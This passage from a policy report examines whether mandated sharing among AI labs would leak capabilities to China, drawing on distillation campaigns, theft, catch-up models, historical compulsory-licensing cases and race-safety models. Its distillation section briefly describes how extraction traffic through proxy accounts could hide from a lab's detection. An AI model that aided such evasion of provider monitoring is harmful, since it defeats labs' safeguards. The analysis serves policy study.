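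Even if every attribution is correct, the number of exchanges does not show how much capability leaked. DeepSeek, the best known of the three labs in Anthropic's February report, made only about 1 percent of the exchanges, but some of its requests had Claude grade answers, which can be more useful for training than ordinary conversation. The US agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese firms' development strategy, according to CyberScoop, whereas Chan thinks it explains only part of their progress. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has suggested that the abilities of distilled models may not last. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of the disclosures quantifies distillation's role in China's AI sector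 as a whole.

The campaigns do show how a model's capabilities could leak to a rival under a hosted-access mandate. The accounts Anthropic linked to Alibaba averaged a little over 1,000 exchanges each, which would not stand out for a regular customer. Anthropic says it finds campaigns by looking for repeated patterns across many accounts. Under a mandate, a recipient building products on the leader's model would send millions of legitimate requests for customers the leader may not be able to see. A proxy service could hide among those customers far more easily than it can now.

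A mandate to share information on distillation could also help, because it would remove much of the antitrust worry that FDD expects to discourage the labs from sharing it voluntarily. Punishing the distillers is harder. Lohn says it is unclear whether existing US laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibit distillation. According to Lawfare, the US government also held off on a plan to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist.

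### Theft, recruitment and chips

Evidence on the other routes is thinner. According to Axios, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The case shows how one employee can be both a theft risk and a recruitment risk, and a mandate that gives more people the same secrets would increase the number of employees who pose both risks.

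Lohn expects China's motive to steal American models to grow. Until recently, China could use most American models to learn what they did. In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, so Chinese agencies that want to study a model like that have to steal it. Lohn adds that many AI developers are young companies with little experience of sophisticated espionage.

Chips have moved on a larger scale. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter controls, cites federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others concerning $2.5 billion worth of servers diverted to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. US export law then covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. A rule that took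 effect on November 19 now requires licences for some remote use, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### Why estimates of the gap disagree

This report earlier gave a working range of four to nine months for the gap between American and Chinese models. Lohn estimates about half a year, and in May Anthropic estimated at least several months. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, thinks the gap has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three.

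These estimates partly measure different things. Graylin supports his with usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, where four of the six most-used models in April were Chinese. But by his own account, Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as American ones, so their popularity reflects price as well as capability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models directly. Commey reports that in July it found the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cybersecurity tasks, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. That comparison covers only cybersecurity and groups models by whether they are open-weight or closed, not by country.

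Most estimates also compare public models, so they miss what American labs have built but not released. If a mandate covers internal models, the rival stands to gain more from a leak than the gap between public models suggests.

Anthropic and Graylin also have interests and experience that may affect their judgement. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs and wants tighter controls on them, while Graylin spent 35 years building technology businesses for American multinationals in China. They disagree most about the cause of China's progress. Anthropic thinks Chinese labs have stayed close because of their talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation. Graylin doubts that copying explains most of it, since researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers. This disagreement matters more for a mandate than the exact number of months, because the catch-up time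 depends on which explanation is right.

### From leakage to catch-up time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) formalizes this point by extending the takeoff model described earlier to two countries. Each month the follower advances by $a$ from its own research, plus a fixed share $d$ of its gap $G$ with the leader. The second part is diffusion, which is everything the follower learns from the leader. Diffusion is fast when the gap is wide, because there is a lot to learn, and stops when the gap closes.

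Suppose the leader stops when the gap is $G_0$. The gap then shrinks by $a + dG$ a month. If we add the constant $a/d$ to the gap, the total shrinks in proportion to itself at the rate $d$, so after $t$ months

$$G(t) + \frac{a}{d} = \left(G_0 + \frac{a}{d}\right)e^{-dt}$$

The follower draws level when $G(t) = 0$. Dividing both sides by $a/d$ and taking logarithms gives the catch-up time

$$T = \frac{\ln(1+u)}{d}, \qquad u = \frac{dG_0}{a}$$

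where $u$ is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops.

Nobody observes $u$ directly, but it follows from the lead and the catch-up time. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, its speed was $a + dG_0$ and the lead was $G_0/(a + dG_0)$ months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lead gives

$$\frac{T}{\text{lead}} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

Gan uses a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, both judgements by the AI Futures Project. The ratio of catch-up time to lead is 2, which gives $u \approx 3.9$ and $d = \ln(4.9)/12 \approx 0.13$. Diffusion therefore closes about 13 percent of the gap each month and provides about 80 percent of the follower's progress when the leader stops.

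The follower needs 12 months to make up six months because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap shrinks. If its own research is worth 1 unit a month, the gap is about 29.5 units, and the follower starts out closing 4.9 units a month. After six months it has closed about 70 percent of the gap, and the rest takes another six months.

If a mandate doubled $d$, $u$ would rise to 7.8 and the catch-up time would fall to $\ln(8.8)/0.265$, or about 8.2 months. This would shorten the time the state could safely pause by nearly four months. The follower would reach the old frontier sooner even if the lead measured in model releases had not yet changed.

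This formula assumes that the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. In Gan's full model, that research speeds up as compute grows and as better models help with it, and $d$ is 0.106. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time in the full model, compared with 4.3 in the simple formula. Doubling diffusion in the full model gives a catch-up time of about nine months, so the mandate would shorten the catch-up time by about three months instead of four.

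The table applies the simple formula to other starting points.

| Lead | Catch-up time now | Share of follower's progress from diffusion | $d$ | Catch-up time if $d$ doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 94% | 0.24 | 7.4 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 80% | 0.13 | 8.2 months |
| 8 months | 12 months | 58% | 0.07 | 9.2 months |
| 6 months | 7.7 months | 41% | 0.07 | 6.4 months |

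The last row describes a rival that does most of its own research. The leader loses only 1.3 months to extra leakage, but it had little time to begin with. If the rival relied only on its own research, the catch-up time would equal the six-month lead.

Compute gives a rough idea of which row fits China. In Gan's main case, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same capability. Gan assumes that four times the compute only doubles the pace of research, so 13 percent corresponds to less than 2 percent of the leader's compute. Chinese chips alone might provide close to that. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. But according to Just Security, the Federal Reserve found in October 2025 that China had 14 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and the United States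 74 percent. If both countries put the same share of compute into research, Gan's rule implies that China's own research would run at about 43 percent of the American pace. At 42 percent, Gan's model gives a catch-up time of 7.6 months instead of 12. Which row fits better depends largely on how many foreign chips China can keep using.

No source shows how much a mandate would raise $d$, and doubling it is only a test case. The increase would depend on the form of sharing. A duty to publish all findings could raise $d$ a great deal, while shared compute that stayed under the owner's control might hardly affect it.

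### When withholding delays the wrong people

If the rival would soon get a capability by another route, withholding it from domestic labs protects very little. Commey makes this argument with a model of whether a lab should release the weights of a system that both attackers and defenders can use. A foreign intelligence agency could steal the weights, distil a hosted model or find a comparable foreign one. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains open-source software usually can't do any of these. Withholding may therefore slow the defenders more than the agency.

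In the model, each group obtains an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant rate $\lambda$ per year. The average wait is $1/\lambda$ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. A release gives nothing new to a group that would have had a substitute by then anyway, so this chance measures how much an immediate release helps the group at time $t$. In Commey's illustrative baseline, $\lambda$ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, attackers have a 39 percent chance of still lacking a substitute and defenders have a 50 percent chance, so release helps defenders more if the released model is equally useful to both. If the rates were 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, the chances would be 82 and 22 percent, and release would help attackers almost four times as much.

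The same method can estimate what a mandate adds, since the rates of independent routes add up. Suppose a mandate opens a new route by which the rival would need two years on average, a rate of 0.5 per year. A rival whose existing routes have a combined rate of 0.95 waits 12.6 months on average, and the new route would cut this to 8.3. A rival that already needs only three months would wait 2.7 months instead, because a mandate saves less time when the existing routes are faster.

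Across Commey's 2,048 combinations of assumed inputs, releasing weights with safeguards did best in 44 percent and keeping control did best in 18 percent. With wider ranges for the inputs, control did best in 32 percent. These figures are shares of combinations, not probabilities, and Commey does not conclude that release is usually right.

The argument also has two weaknesses when applied to a mandate. First, access in Commey's model is all or nothing, so a rival with an adequate substitute gains nothing more from the original. That may be reasonable for a tool that finds software flaws, but in a race, a rival with a six-month-old AI model still gains from a newer one. Second, Commey leaves out leakage from selected recipients, which is the main leakage a mandate would cause.

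To apply the argument, a planner would need the six quantities that Commey lists as unmeasured:

1. How long sophisticated rivals need to get an adequate substitute by any route.
2. How long defenders need to get one they can legally use, and at what cost.
3. How long defenders take to turn access into working protection.
4. How many attackers could act only if release were public, and how much harm they would do.
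5. How much extra defence wider access produces, and whether capability is cheaper to turn into attack or protection.
6. How often the owner's controls block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether sensitive data can stay with the defender.

Under a sharing mandate, domestic recipients replace many of these defenders, and the planner must also estimate how often recipients leak. The first quantity matters most, and the public gap between models is a poor substitute for it. A rival may be able to download a model long before it has the chips to run it, or may have stolen one that was never made public. Commey suggests recording when each model is announced, when it is offered as a hosted service, when its weights become available, and when a given group can actually use it. A planner could compare those dates for past American models with the dates when Chinese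 labs had something adequate for the same task.

### More places to attack

A mandate to share weights puts the best model in more places, each with its own staff and computers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether to merge Western efforts to build human-level AI, says that more projects likewise mean more security systems that can fail and possibly more models to protect. But it adds that a single project might attract heavier and earlier attacks, and that some weak points, such as staff and buildings, grow with the total size of the effort. It also points out that a government could provide strong security to several projects or require it of them. It reaches no firm view on whether merging would make theft less likely.

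Their comparison does not quite match a sharing mandate, because the separate labs already exist. The mandate gives the best model to the least secure lab. Suppose lab A has the best model, and the rival has a 5 percent chance each year of stealing weights from A, 10 percent from B and 20 percent from C. Before the mandate, the chance that the rival steals A's model is 5 percent. Once all three labs hold a copy, the chance is $1 - 0.95 \times 0.9 \times 0.8$, or about 32 percent. If the law brings B and C up to A's standard, the chance is still 14 percent. To return to 5 percent, each lab would need to cut its risk to 1.7 percent, a third of A's original risk.

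These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the three risks as independent. A rival with a fixed number of skilled hackers would have to divide them among the labs, which would lower the total. But B and C would attract attacks they did not face when they held weaker models. Theft also bypasses the gradual diffusion in Gan's formula, if the rival has the chips to run what it steals.

A mandate could require recipients to meet a security standard before they receive anything, which would give the government more leverage than it has now. Lohn calls the existing California and New York laws generic and wants more specific federal rules for companies large enough to afford them. But Graylin thinks securing software and know-how is almost impossible, and cites reports that unauthorised people gained access to Mythos and that Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of its coding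 tool. Better security can reduce the extra risk of sharing weights, but is unlikely to remove it when the number of copies triples.

If the state ordered hosted access instead, the risk of theft in the example would remain at about 5 percent, and security spending could go mainly to one site. The state would then have to check the customers of B and C as well as their computers.

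## What earlier sharing orders did for foreign competitors

Evidence on who gains from forced sharing has to come from industries other than AI. Since 1917 the US government has ordered or arranged sharing among makers of aircraft, rubber, telephone equipment, televisions, nuclear reactors, copiers and computer chips. Three antitrust orders each opened a leading company's patents to anyone who applied. Four other programmes limited sharing to smaller groups, usually of American firms.

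| Case | What companies could get | Who could get it | What the sharer received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell System, 1956 | All of Bell's existing patents | Any applicant | No royalties, but access to recipients' patents for a reasonable fee |
| RCA, 1958 | Radio and television patents, with technical information | Any applicant | Royalties on later patents only |
| Xerox, 1975 | Copier patents, American and foreign | Any applicant | Three free licences per firm, then up to 1.5 percent of the recipient's revenue |
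| Aircraft patent pool, 1917 | Members' aircraft patents | Manufacturers that joined | A fee for each aircraft |
| Synthetic rubber, from 1941 | Patents and technical information | Companies in the government programme | Government money for plants and research |
| Atomic Energy Act, 1954 | Secret reactor data and some private patents | Mainly American firms with an access permit | Reasonable royalties on patents |
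| Sematech, 1987 | Joint research on chip manufacturing | US-owned chipmakers that paid dues | A share of the results, with the government paying about half |

### Bell and the transistor

AT&T's Bell System ran most of the American telephone network, built its own equipment and did its research at Bell Labs. The government sued it for shutting other firms out of the telephone equipment market. They settled in 1956 through a consent decree, a settlement that a court makes binding. Bell had to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones.

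*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared how many later inventions built on Bell's patents and on closely matched patents from other owners. It found a lasting increase in inventions building on Bell's patents after the decree. Their 2017 working paper put the increase at 17 percent and attributed it mainly to young and small companies. An earlier draft, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, found that citations to Bell's patents rose by 7 percent and patenting in the affected fields by 17 percent.

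All of the increase came from outside telecommunications. Bell still owned the network and bought equipment from its own factories, so rival equipment makers had few customers even with free use of its patents. An AI mandate could also fall short if recipients get the leader's findings but lack the chips or customers to use them.

Sony, the best-known foreign beneficiary of Bell's technology, got access before the decree. Bell began licensing the transistor to American and foreign firms in 1952 and taught them how to make it. Sony, then a Tokyo company under another name, was one of the early licensees and was selling transistor radios by 1955. The decree cannot have caused a transfer that began four years earlier, but the lawsuit might have, since the government filed it in 1949 and Bell had reason to look generous while it was pending.

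### RCA and its foreign licensees

Under a 1958 consent decree, RCA, the dominant owner of American radio and television patents, put about 100 colour television patents into a royalty-free pool and made at least 12,000 others available to anyone for free, Time magazine reported. According to the Justice Department's summary in Television Digest (1958), RCA also had to license any radio and television patents it acquired over the next ten years at reasonable royalties. During those ten years, it had to give licensees the technical information they needed to use its patents, at roughly what it cost RCA to provide.

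This deprived RCA of a large income. The government had estimated RCA's royalties at $96 million for 1952 to 1956, and after the decree almost nobody in the United States had to pay for the existing patents, Television Digest reported. In the usual account, RCA then turned to foreign licensees, above all in Japan, to replace the lost domestic income. According to the jacket of Sobel's (1986) company history, *RCA*, the company licensed enough technology to the Japanese to damage the whole American consumer electronics industry, but the jacket does not name the decree as a cause.

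RCA had foreign licensing arrangements well before 1958. The government's complaint alleged that RCA had already given foreign patent pools exclusive control over its patents abroad, so some Japanese and European firms would have had its technology anyway. RCA's decline also had causes unrelated to licensing. Sobel writes that RCA made a costly, failed attempt to compete with IBM in computers and that its chief executive, David Sarnoff, neglected to develop managers.

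A different clause of the decree probably helped foreign firms more. It barred RCA from licensing any patent, American or foreign, with an understanding that the licensee would limit its imports or exports. RCA therefore could not use a licence to stop a Japanese firm from shipping televisions to the United States. The Justice Department wanted competition, and import limits would have worked against that. A state that orders AI labs to share with domestic competitors would want the opposite clause, but its antitrust authority might object.

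### Xerox and the Japanese copier makers

The best evidence on foreign gains comes from the Xerox case. Xerox held more than 2,000 patents on plain-paper copiers and refused to license any of them to rival makers. In 1972 it had about 95 percent of the US market for these copiers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of monopolising that market. In the 1975 settlement, Xerox agreed to license all its copier patents, including those of its joint ventures in Europe and Japan and any it received until 1981. It also agreed to drop its patent lawsuits.

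More than a dozen firms entered the copier market. Between 1972 and 1977, prices fell by more than 30 percent, and Xerox's share of new placements fell from almost 100 percent to under 20 percent. Xerox already faced competition when the order came, since IBM had introduced a plain-paper copier in 1970 and Litton in 1972. ITIF's *US Antitrust as an Anti-Competitiveness Weapon* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, nevertheless blames the order for Xerox's loss of share and for handing the industry to Japan.

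*Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation* (Mamrak, 2023) separates the effect of the order from other trends by comparing 2,210 narrow technology categories from 1970 to 1985. Of these, 313 contained at least one patent that Xerox had to license. Patenting by other firms grew faster in categories where Xerox's patents made up a larger share, as expected if the order mattered. Each extra percentage point of Xerox's share went with 0.19 more US patent applications a year after 1975. Across all categories, this comes to about 160 extra applications a year, an increase of 1.4 percent.

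Japanese firms account for most of the increase. Mamrak's separate estimates are 0.143 for Japanese applicants, 0.029 for Americans and 0.020 for everyone else, or about 120 of the 160 extra applications for Japan and about 25 for the United States. The American estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but its margin of error is wide, and the order's true effect on American firms could have been a gain of nearly 90 applications a year.

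Japanese firms were already patenting more every year, in copiers and elsewhere, so the order could look more important than it was. Mamrak therefore measures how much each firm's earlier patents overlapped with Xerox's. Patenting sped up sharply after 1975 among the Japanese firms with the greatest overlap and grew more slowly among the others. Applications to the Japanese patent office rose similarly, so the result doesn't just reflect Japanese firms seeking American protection for old inventions. Japanese copier exports to the United States also rose more than other exports.

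Canon had launched a plain-paper copier in 1970 using its own process, so Japanese firms would probably still have entered the American market without the order, but later or with more legal trouble.

American and Japanese firms had the same right to Xerox's patents but used them differently. IBM and Kodak targeted the large, fast machines where Xerox made most of its money, while Canon, Ricoh, Sharp and others built small, cheap desktop copiers for customers Xerox had mostly ignored. Mamrak thinks this strategy explains at least part of the difference, though the evidence is mostly descriptive.

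Xerox itself filed about 16 to 30 fewer patents a year than a comparison group of Siemens, Bell and Westinghouse, weighted to match Xerox's earlier record. Mamrak considers this an upper limit on the fall in research, because Xerox had less reason to patent inventions it would have to license. A lab under an AI mandate would have a similar reason to avoid disclosing its findings, and a regulator might mistake that for a slowdown in research.

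### Sharing within a closed group

In 1917 the Wright-Martin and Curtiss companies owned the main American aircraft patents, and disputes over them threatened wartime production. Under government pressure, the manufacturers pooled their patents. Members paid a fee for each aircraft they built, and most of the money went to the two main owners. The pool ended the legal fight, but it held little that would have helped foreign competitors. European aircraft were better than American ones, and one of the main warplanes that American factories built was a British design.

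The synthetic rubber programme started from a similar position. After Japan seized the rubber plantations of Southeast Asia, the government had Standard Oil of New Jersey and the big tyre companies share their patents and technical information, and paid for plants that the companies operated. By 1945 the United States made most of its rubber synthetically. Part of the technology had come from the German chemical company IG Farben, so Germany had little to learn. Canada took part as an ally and built its own plant. These two cases show that rivals can share quickly when a government pays and the need is urgent. They are much weaker evidence about leakage, because the country doing the sharing was not ahead.

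The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covered a technology in which the United States led. The Atomic Energy Commission issued access permits to companies that wanted classified information for civilian uses, and their staff needed security clearance to see it. The Commission could also make owners of important civilian patents license them to other companies for a reasonable royalty, but it appears never to have used this power. Foreign countries got American reactor technology mostly through government agreements and commercial licences, such as Westinghouse's licence to the French company Framatome. Little may have leaked through the permits, but the act's effect on foreign competitors is hard to isolate because the government was also promoting nuclear power abroad. The Soviet Union had already obtained bomb secrets by spying on the wartime project, which was far more closely guarded.

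Sematech is the closest of the four to an AI sharing programme. Fourteen American chipmakers formed it in 1987 to improve their manufacturing technology after losing ground to Japan. Its budget was about $200 million a year. Member companies lent it about half of its 400 technical staff while continuing their own secret research.

Foreign companies could not join Sematech. It turned away Hitachi's American subsidiary in 1988, according to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996). *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) reports that Sematech also rejected NEC, which had a factory in the United States. But members could form joint ventures with foreign companies, and suppliers who developed machines with Sematech's help could sell them abroad. At first these suppliers had to wait a year before selling the machines to non-members. After suppliers and non-members objected strongly,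 Sematech dropped this rule in late 1991 and kept only members' right to buy first, which gave them a lead of six to nine months.

Sematech eventually opened to foreign companies too. It brought them into a project on larger silicon wafers in 1995, and by 1999 it had become International Sematech, which soon had eight American and five foreign members. An AI mandate might come under similar pressure to include foreign companies if its recipients have foreign partners, or if suppliers want to sell what they learn to everyone.

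### What Sematech did to research spending

Irwin and Klenow compared the research spending of Sematech members with that of other US chip companies from 1970 to 1993. They estimate that membership cut research spending by about 1.4 percent of sales, or roughly $300 million a year for the members together. This is about 9 percent of what the industry would otherwise have spent. They interpret the cut as a sign that members stopped duplicating one another's work.

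A simple model in their article shows what the estimate would mean. Suppose 14 equal members each contribute 1 percent of their sales and the government matches it, so the pool equals 28 percent of one member's sales. If a dollar in the pool replaces $\theta$ dollars of a member's own research, each member can cut its own research by $28\theta$ percent of sales. It also pays 1 percent in dues, so its total spending falls by

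$$28\theta - 1 \text{ percent of sales}$$

A fall of 1.4 percent gives $\theta \approx 0.09$, so a dollar of joint research replaced only about nine cents of research at each member, but about $1.20 across all 14. Actual dues were capped at $15 million, which made the pool smaller relative to the sales of large members and would imply a higher $\theta$.

The estimate is fragile. The sample included only six of the 14 members, and many of its 71 companies did not make integrated circuits. When Flamm and Wang reanalysed the data, they found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of results, and that one reported effect of −1.04 should have been about −0.01. With a cleaner sample, some versions of their analysis showed a long-run cut in members' research spending of around 2 percent of sales. When they added more firms and five more years, the margins of error became very large. They conclude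 that Sematech probably reduced members' research spending somewhat, but express doubts even about that.

They also argue that members could spend less and still learn as much, because one joint project can replace the same project done separately at each company. Sharing can also make new research worthwhile. If two firms need the same three preliminary projects before they can start on different products, splitting the cost may make both products profitable. So a regulator could not tell from a fall in lab spending under a mandate whether capabilities were advancing more slowly.

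Whether Sematech helped American firms compete with Japanese firms is also uncertain. American firms recovered market share after 1987, but the dollar had weakened, the United States had signed a chip trade agreement with Japan, and demand had shifted from memory chips to microprocessors. Irwin and Klenow think these changes may explain most of the recovery.

### How patents differ from AI secrets

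Patents are public, so Canon's engineers could read Xerox's in 1970, but Canon risked a lawsuit if it used them in a product. The Xerox order gave companies permission to use this public knowledge, and the increase in Japanese patenting measures the value of that permission.

An AI lab's training methods and weights are secret. A mandate to share them with domestic competitors creates new copies, and a foreign lab that gets one can use it without permission. Even if American courts banned its products, it could still use the model at home. Japanese copier companies, by contrast, wanted to sell in the United States, so they had to settle the patent question. A company with a patent licence also still had to design and build a copier, while a lab with stolen weights and enough chips can run the model immediately.

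The government could not have hidden Xerox's patents from Japan, but it can try to keep a shared AI model inside a group of vetted companies. Sematech and the atomic access permits are therefore better guides to a closed mandate, though the evidence on them is weaker. The results of the Xerox and Bell antitrust orders are more relevant to a mandate that requires publication. Patent counts would also miss much of what matters in AI, because labs keep many improvements secret.

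After the Xerox order, American customers got cheaper copiers whether the maker was American or Japanese, and Japan was an ally. ITIF stresses that losing leadership to China would be more serious than losing it to Japan. An AI mandate that helped Chinese labs as much as the Xerox order helped Japanese copier makers might still lower prices for Americans, but a government concerned about the race with China would probably count it as a failure.

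### Eligibility, know-how and payment

Foreign firms benefited in the Xerox case because they too were eligible for licences, and it would have been hard to exclude them without losing most of the extra invention. If only American firms had received licences, and had responded as Mamrak's estimates suggest, patenting would have risen by about 25 applications a year instead of 160. A planner who cares mainly about the race between countries might accept the smaller gain. An intermediate option is to set conditions for recipients, as the US court did when it ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. Nationality alone is a weak condition, because Sematech's American members had foreign partners and its suppliers had foreign customers.

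Being able to use what was shared mattered at least as much as having the right to it. In the Xerox case, only established companies with experience in related technology increased their patenting, and start-ups had no detectable gain. Charles River Associates' *How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case* (2026), a summary of the published version of Mamrak's study, says compulsory licensing succeeds when patents are the main barrier to entry and entrants are well placed to use them. The leading Chinese AI labs have skilled staff and models close to the frontier, so they are the kind of company that would benefit most from a leak. Small domestic developers may benefit least, unless the mandate also gives them compute and help.

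Such help spreads know-how that documents leave out. Executives at Sematech's member companies told government auditors that technology spread most easily through direct contact between people. ITIF claims that the FTC also made Xerox hand over blueprints and technical specifications to its Japanese competitors, but Mamrak's account of the settlement does not mention this. If ITIF is right, the order gave competitors more than permission to use Xerox's patents, and Mamrak's estimates include the effect of that help. Limiting an AI mandate to documents would make it less useful to foreign competitors, but also to domestic ones.

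Finally, a company's reasons for sharing depend on what it receives in return. Mamrak argues that Xerox refused to license voluntarily because competition would have cost it more than royalties could bring in. The order capped royalties, which did little to make licensing more attractive. RCA lost most of its domestic patent income, which gave it a reason to earn more abroad even if it already had foreign licensees. Bell could afford to give its patents away because telephone revenue paid for its research. Bell Labs lost that protection when the government broke up AT&T under a 1982 decree, and an article in the Network Law Review argues that this threatened the laboratory's survival.

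Sematech's members paid for research and received the results, so none of them had to give away an existing lead. After federal funding ended in 1996, they increased their own funding for the research. A lab that must hand its best model to competitors is closer to RCA's or Xerox's position, and if it were paid little under the mandate, it would have more reason to sell to foreign customers where the law allows.

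## Working out the effect on the race between states

A government considering a mandate may worry that a foreign rival will pick up what its labs share, and also that the two states will race harder. Leaks would partly ease the second worry, because neither state gains much by hurrying if any lead soon leaks away. If the shared material stays inside the country, the lead is safer, but both states keep their full incentive to race.

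### How leakage changes the odds and the pressure

In Gan's contest between labs, each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning by $e^{\kappa}$. Suppose the same formula holds between two states, and a share $b$ of any lead leaks to the state behind. Out of a lead of $L$ months, only $(1-b)L$ months remain, so the leader's chance of winning, $p$, satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{\kappa(1-b)L}$$

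Leakage therefore has the same effect as lowering decisiveness from $\kappa$ to $\kappa(1-b)$. This extension is an illustration, not one of Gan's results. It takes $\kappa = 0.075$ a month from a model of companies competing for a commercial prize, and nobody has measured $\kappa$ for states.

The pressure to hurry depends on how much one more month of lead adds to the chance of winning. Differentiating the formula gives this increase as $\kappa(1-b)p(1-p)$. The table shows both results for a 12-month lead.

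| Share of the lead that leaks | Effective decisiveness | Leader's chance of winning | Gain from one more month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.075 | 71% | 1.5 points |
| A quarter | 0.056 | 66% | 1.3 points |
| Half | 0.038 | 61% | 0.9 points |
| Three quarters | 0.019 | 56% | 0.5 points |

If half of the lead leaks, the leader's chance of winning falls by 10 percentage points, but both states gain about 40 percent less from speeding up by a month.

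Leakage can also increase the pressure to race. If $\kappa$ were 0.3, a 12-month lead would win 97 percent of the time, and another month would add only 0.8 points because the leader is already nearly certain to win. If half the lead leaked, the leader's chance would fall to 86 percent and another month would add 1.8 points. In this formula, further leakage reduces the pressure only once the leader's chance of winning is below about 82 percent.

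The effect on the race also depends on the kind of leak. If the rival steals one copy of a model's weights, it gains a fixed number of months, and any lead built afterward counts in full. A theft that wiped out six months of a 12-month lead would cut the leader's chance to 61 percent, the same as when half of every lead leaks. But one more month of lead would then add 1.8 points to that chance, up from 1.5 before the theft. Both kinds of leak therefore reduce the leader's advantage, but theft makes the race more intense, while a steady flow of findings makes it calmer. This is another reason to worry more about sharing weights than about sharing findings.

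In Gan's two-country model, a steady flow behaves like a share of the lead because diffusion lets the follower close a fixed fraction $d$ of the gap each month. If the leader advances at a constant speed $\nu$ and the follower's own research advances at $a$, the gap settles at $(\nu - a)/d$. Doubling $d$ halves the leader's lasting gap at any given speed.

The formula also assumes that information leaks from whichever state is ahead to the one behind. If the rival keeps its own secrets, any lead it gained later would retain its full value, so it would still have a strong reason to overtake.

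### What decisiveness does to safety

A state should also care about how safely the winner behaves. Emery-Xu and colleagues model this by giving each state a research capability drawn at random from 0 to $\mu$. Each state then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1, which reduces its performance in the race by $s$. A state that loses to a careful rival gets a payoff of $1 - \eta$, where $\eta$ is enmity, how much the state dislikes the other side winning. A disaster leaves both states with nothing.

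In the simplest version, neither state knows even its own capability, and both choose

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\mu}{2\eta D}\right)$$

where $D$ rises from 0 to 1 as decisiveness, $m$, increases. With $\mu = 1$, the model's assumptions give $D = (2/m)\ln\cosh(m/2)$. With enmity at 0.9, there is no risk of disaster at $m = 2$, a 3 percent risk at $m = 3$ and a 28 percent risk at $m = 6$. As $m$ increases without limit, the risk approaches 44 percent.

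Combined with the leakage formula, this implies that if half of any lead leaked in either direction, a race with $m = 6$ would behave like one with $m = 3$, and the risk would fall from 28 to 3 percent. In a race with $m = 20$, the same leakage would reduce the risk only from 40 to 36 percent. Leakage improves safety most when the race is only moderately decisive to begin with.

This benefit assumes that only the winner uses the technology. A rival that obtains leaked capabilities may use them too, and then a disaster can start on either side. Emery-Xu and colleagues model this by putting a weight $\gamma$ on the winner's safety and $1-\gamma$ on the loser's. In the simplest version, this multiplies the safety level by $\gamma + (1-\gamma)(1-\eta)$ before the limit of 1 applies. With equal weights and enmity at 0.9, the multiplier is 0.55, because each state bears the full burden of its own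 caution but affects only half of the danger. If leakage cut $m$ from 6 to 3 and also led both states to use the technology, the risk would rise from 28 percent to 46 percent. A planner therefore can't count leakage as a safety benefit without knowing what the rival would do with the material.

A mandate that requires labs to publish their findings also lets the rival state see how far they have got. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety sharply to win when they learn they are close. In their main example, openness makes the race riskier than secrecy only when $m$ is above 6.

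Cold War history illustrates both cases. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States could see that it was only slightly behind. It sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. Secrecy worsened the race in long-range missiles. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately believed them. By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The American total passed 1,000 by 1965. These examples fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, and other causes also contributed to both. If the present gap of four to nine months counts as close, publication could make a decisive AI race more dangerous.

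### National strength and luck

So far, this section has treated the state as a single contestant, but its labs' results can combine in different ways. If the state does only as well as its best lab, sharing lab A's model with labs B and C gives the state two more teams that could make the next breakthrough, though it does not directly advance the frontier.

The logistic formula follows from assuming that each contestant's performance includes a random term, representing luck, with a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for the largest of many random values. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this form, with a spread that shrinks as decisiveness rises. The best of $n$ independent Gumbel attempts is also Gumbel with the same spread, but its average is higher by $\ln(n)/\kappa$. At $\kappa = 0.075$, three independent labs give a state the equivalent of a 14.6-month head start over a state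 with one equally good lab, without making the contest more decisive.

If the three labs instead merge into one programme whose luck is the average of theirs, the spread shrinks by a factor of about 1.7. The outcome then depends less on luck and more on which state is ahead. The next table, again an illustration and not a published result, assumes that each state has three equal labs and that the home state's labs are 12 months ahead of the foreign ones.

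| Which states merge their labs' work | Home state's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Neither | 71% |
| Both | 81% |
| Only the home state | 48% |

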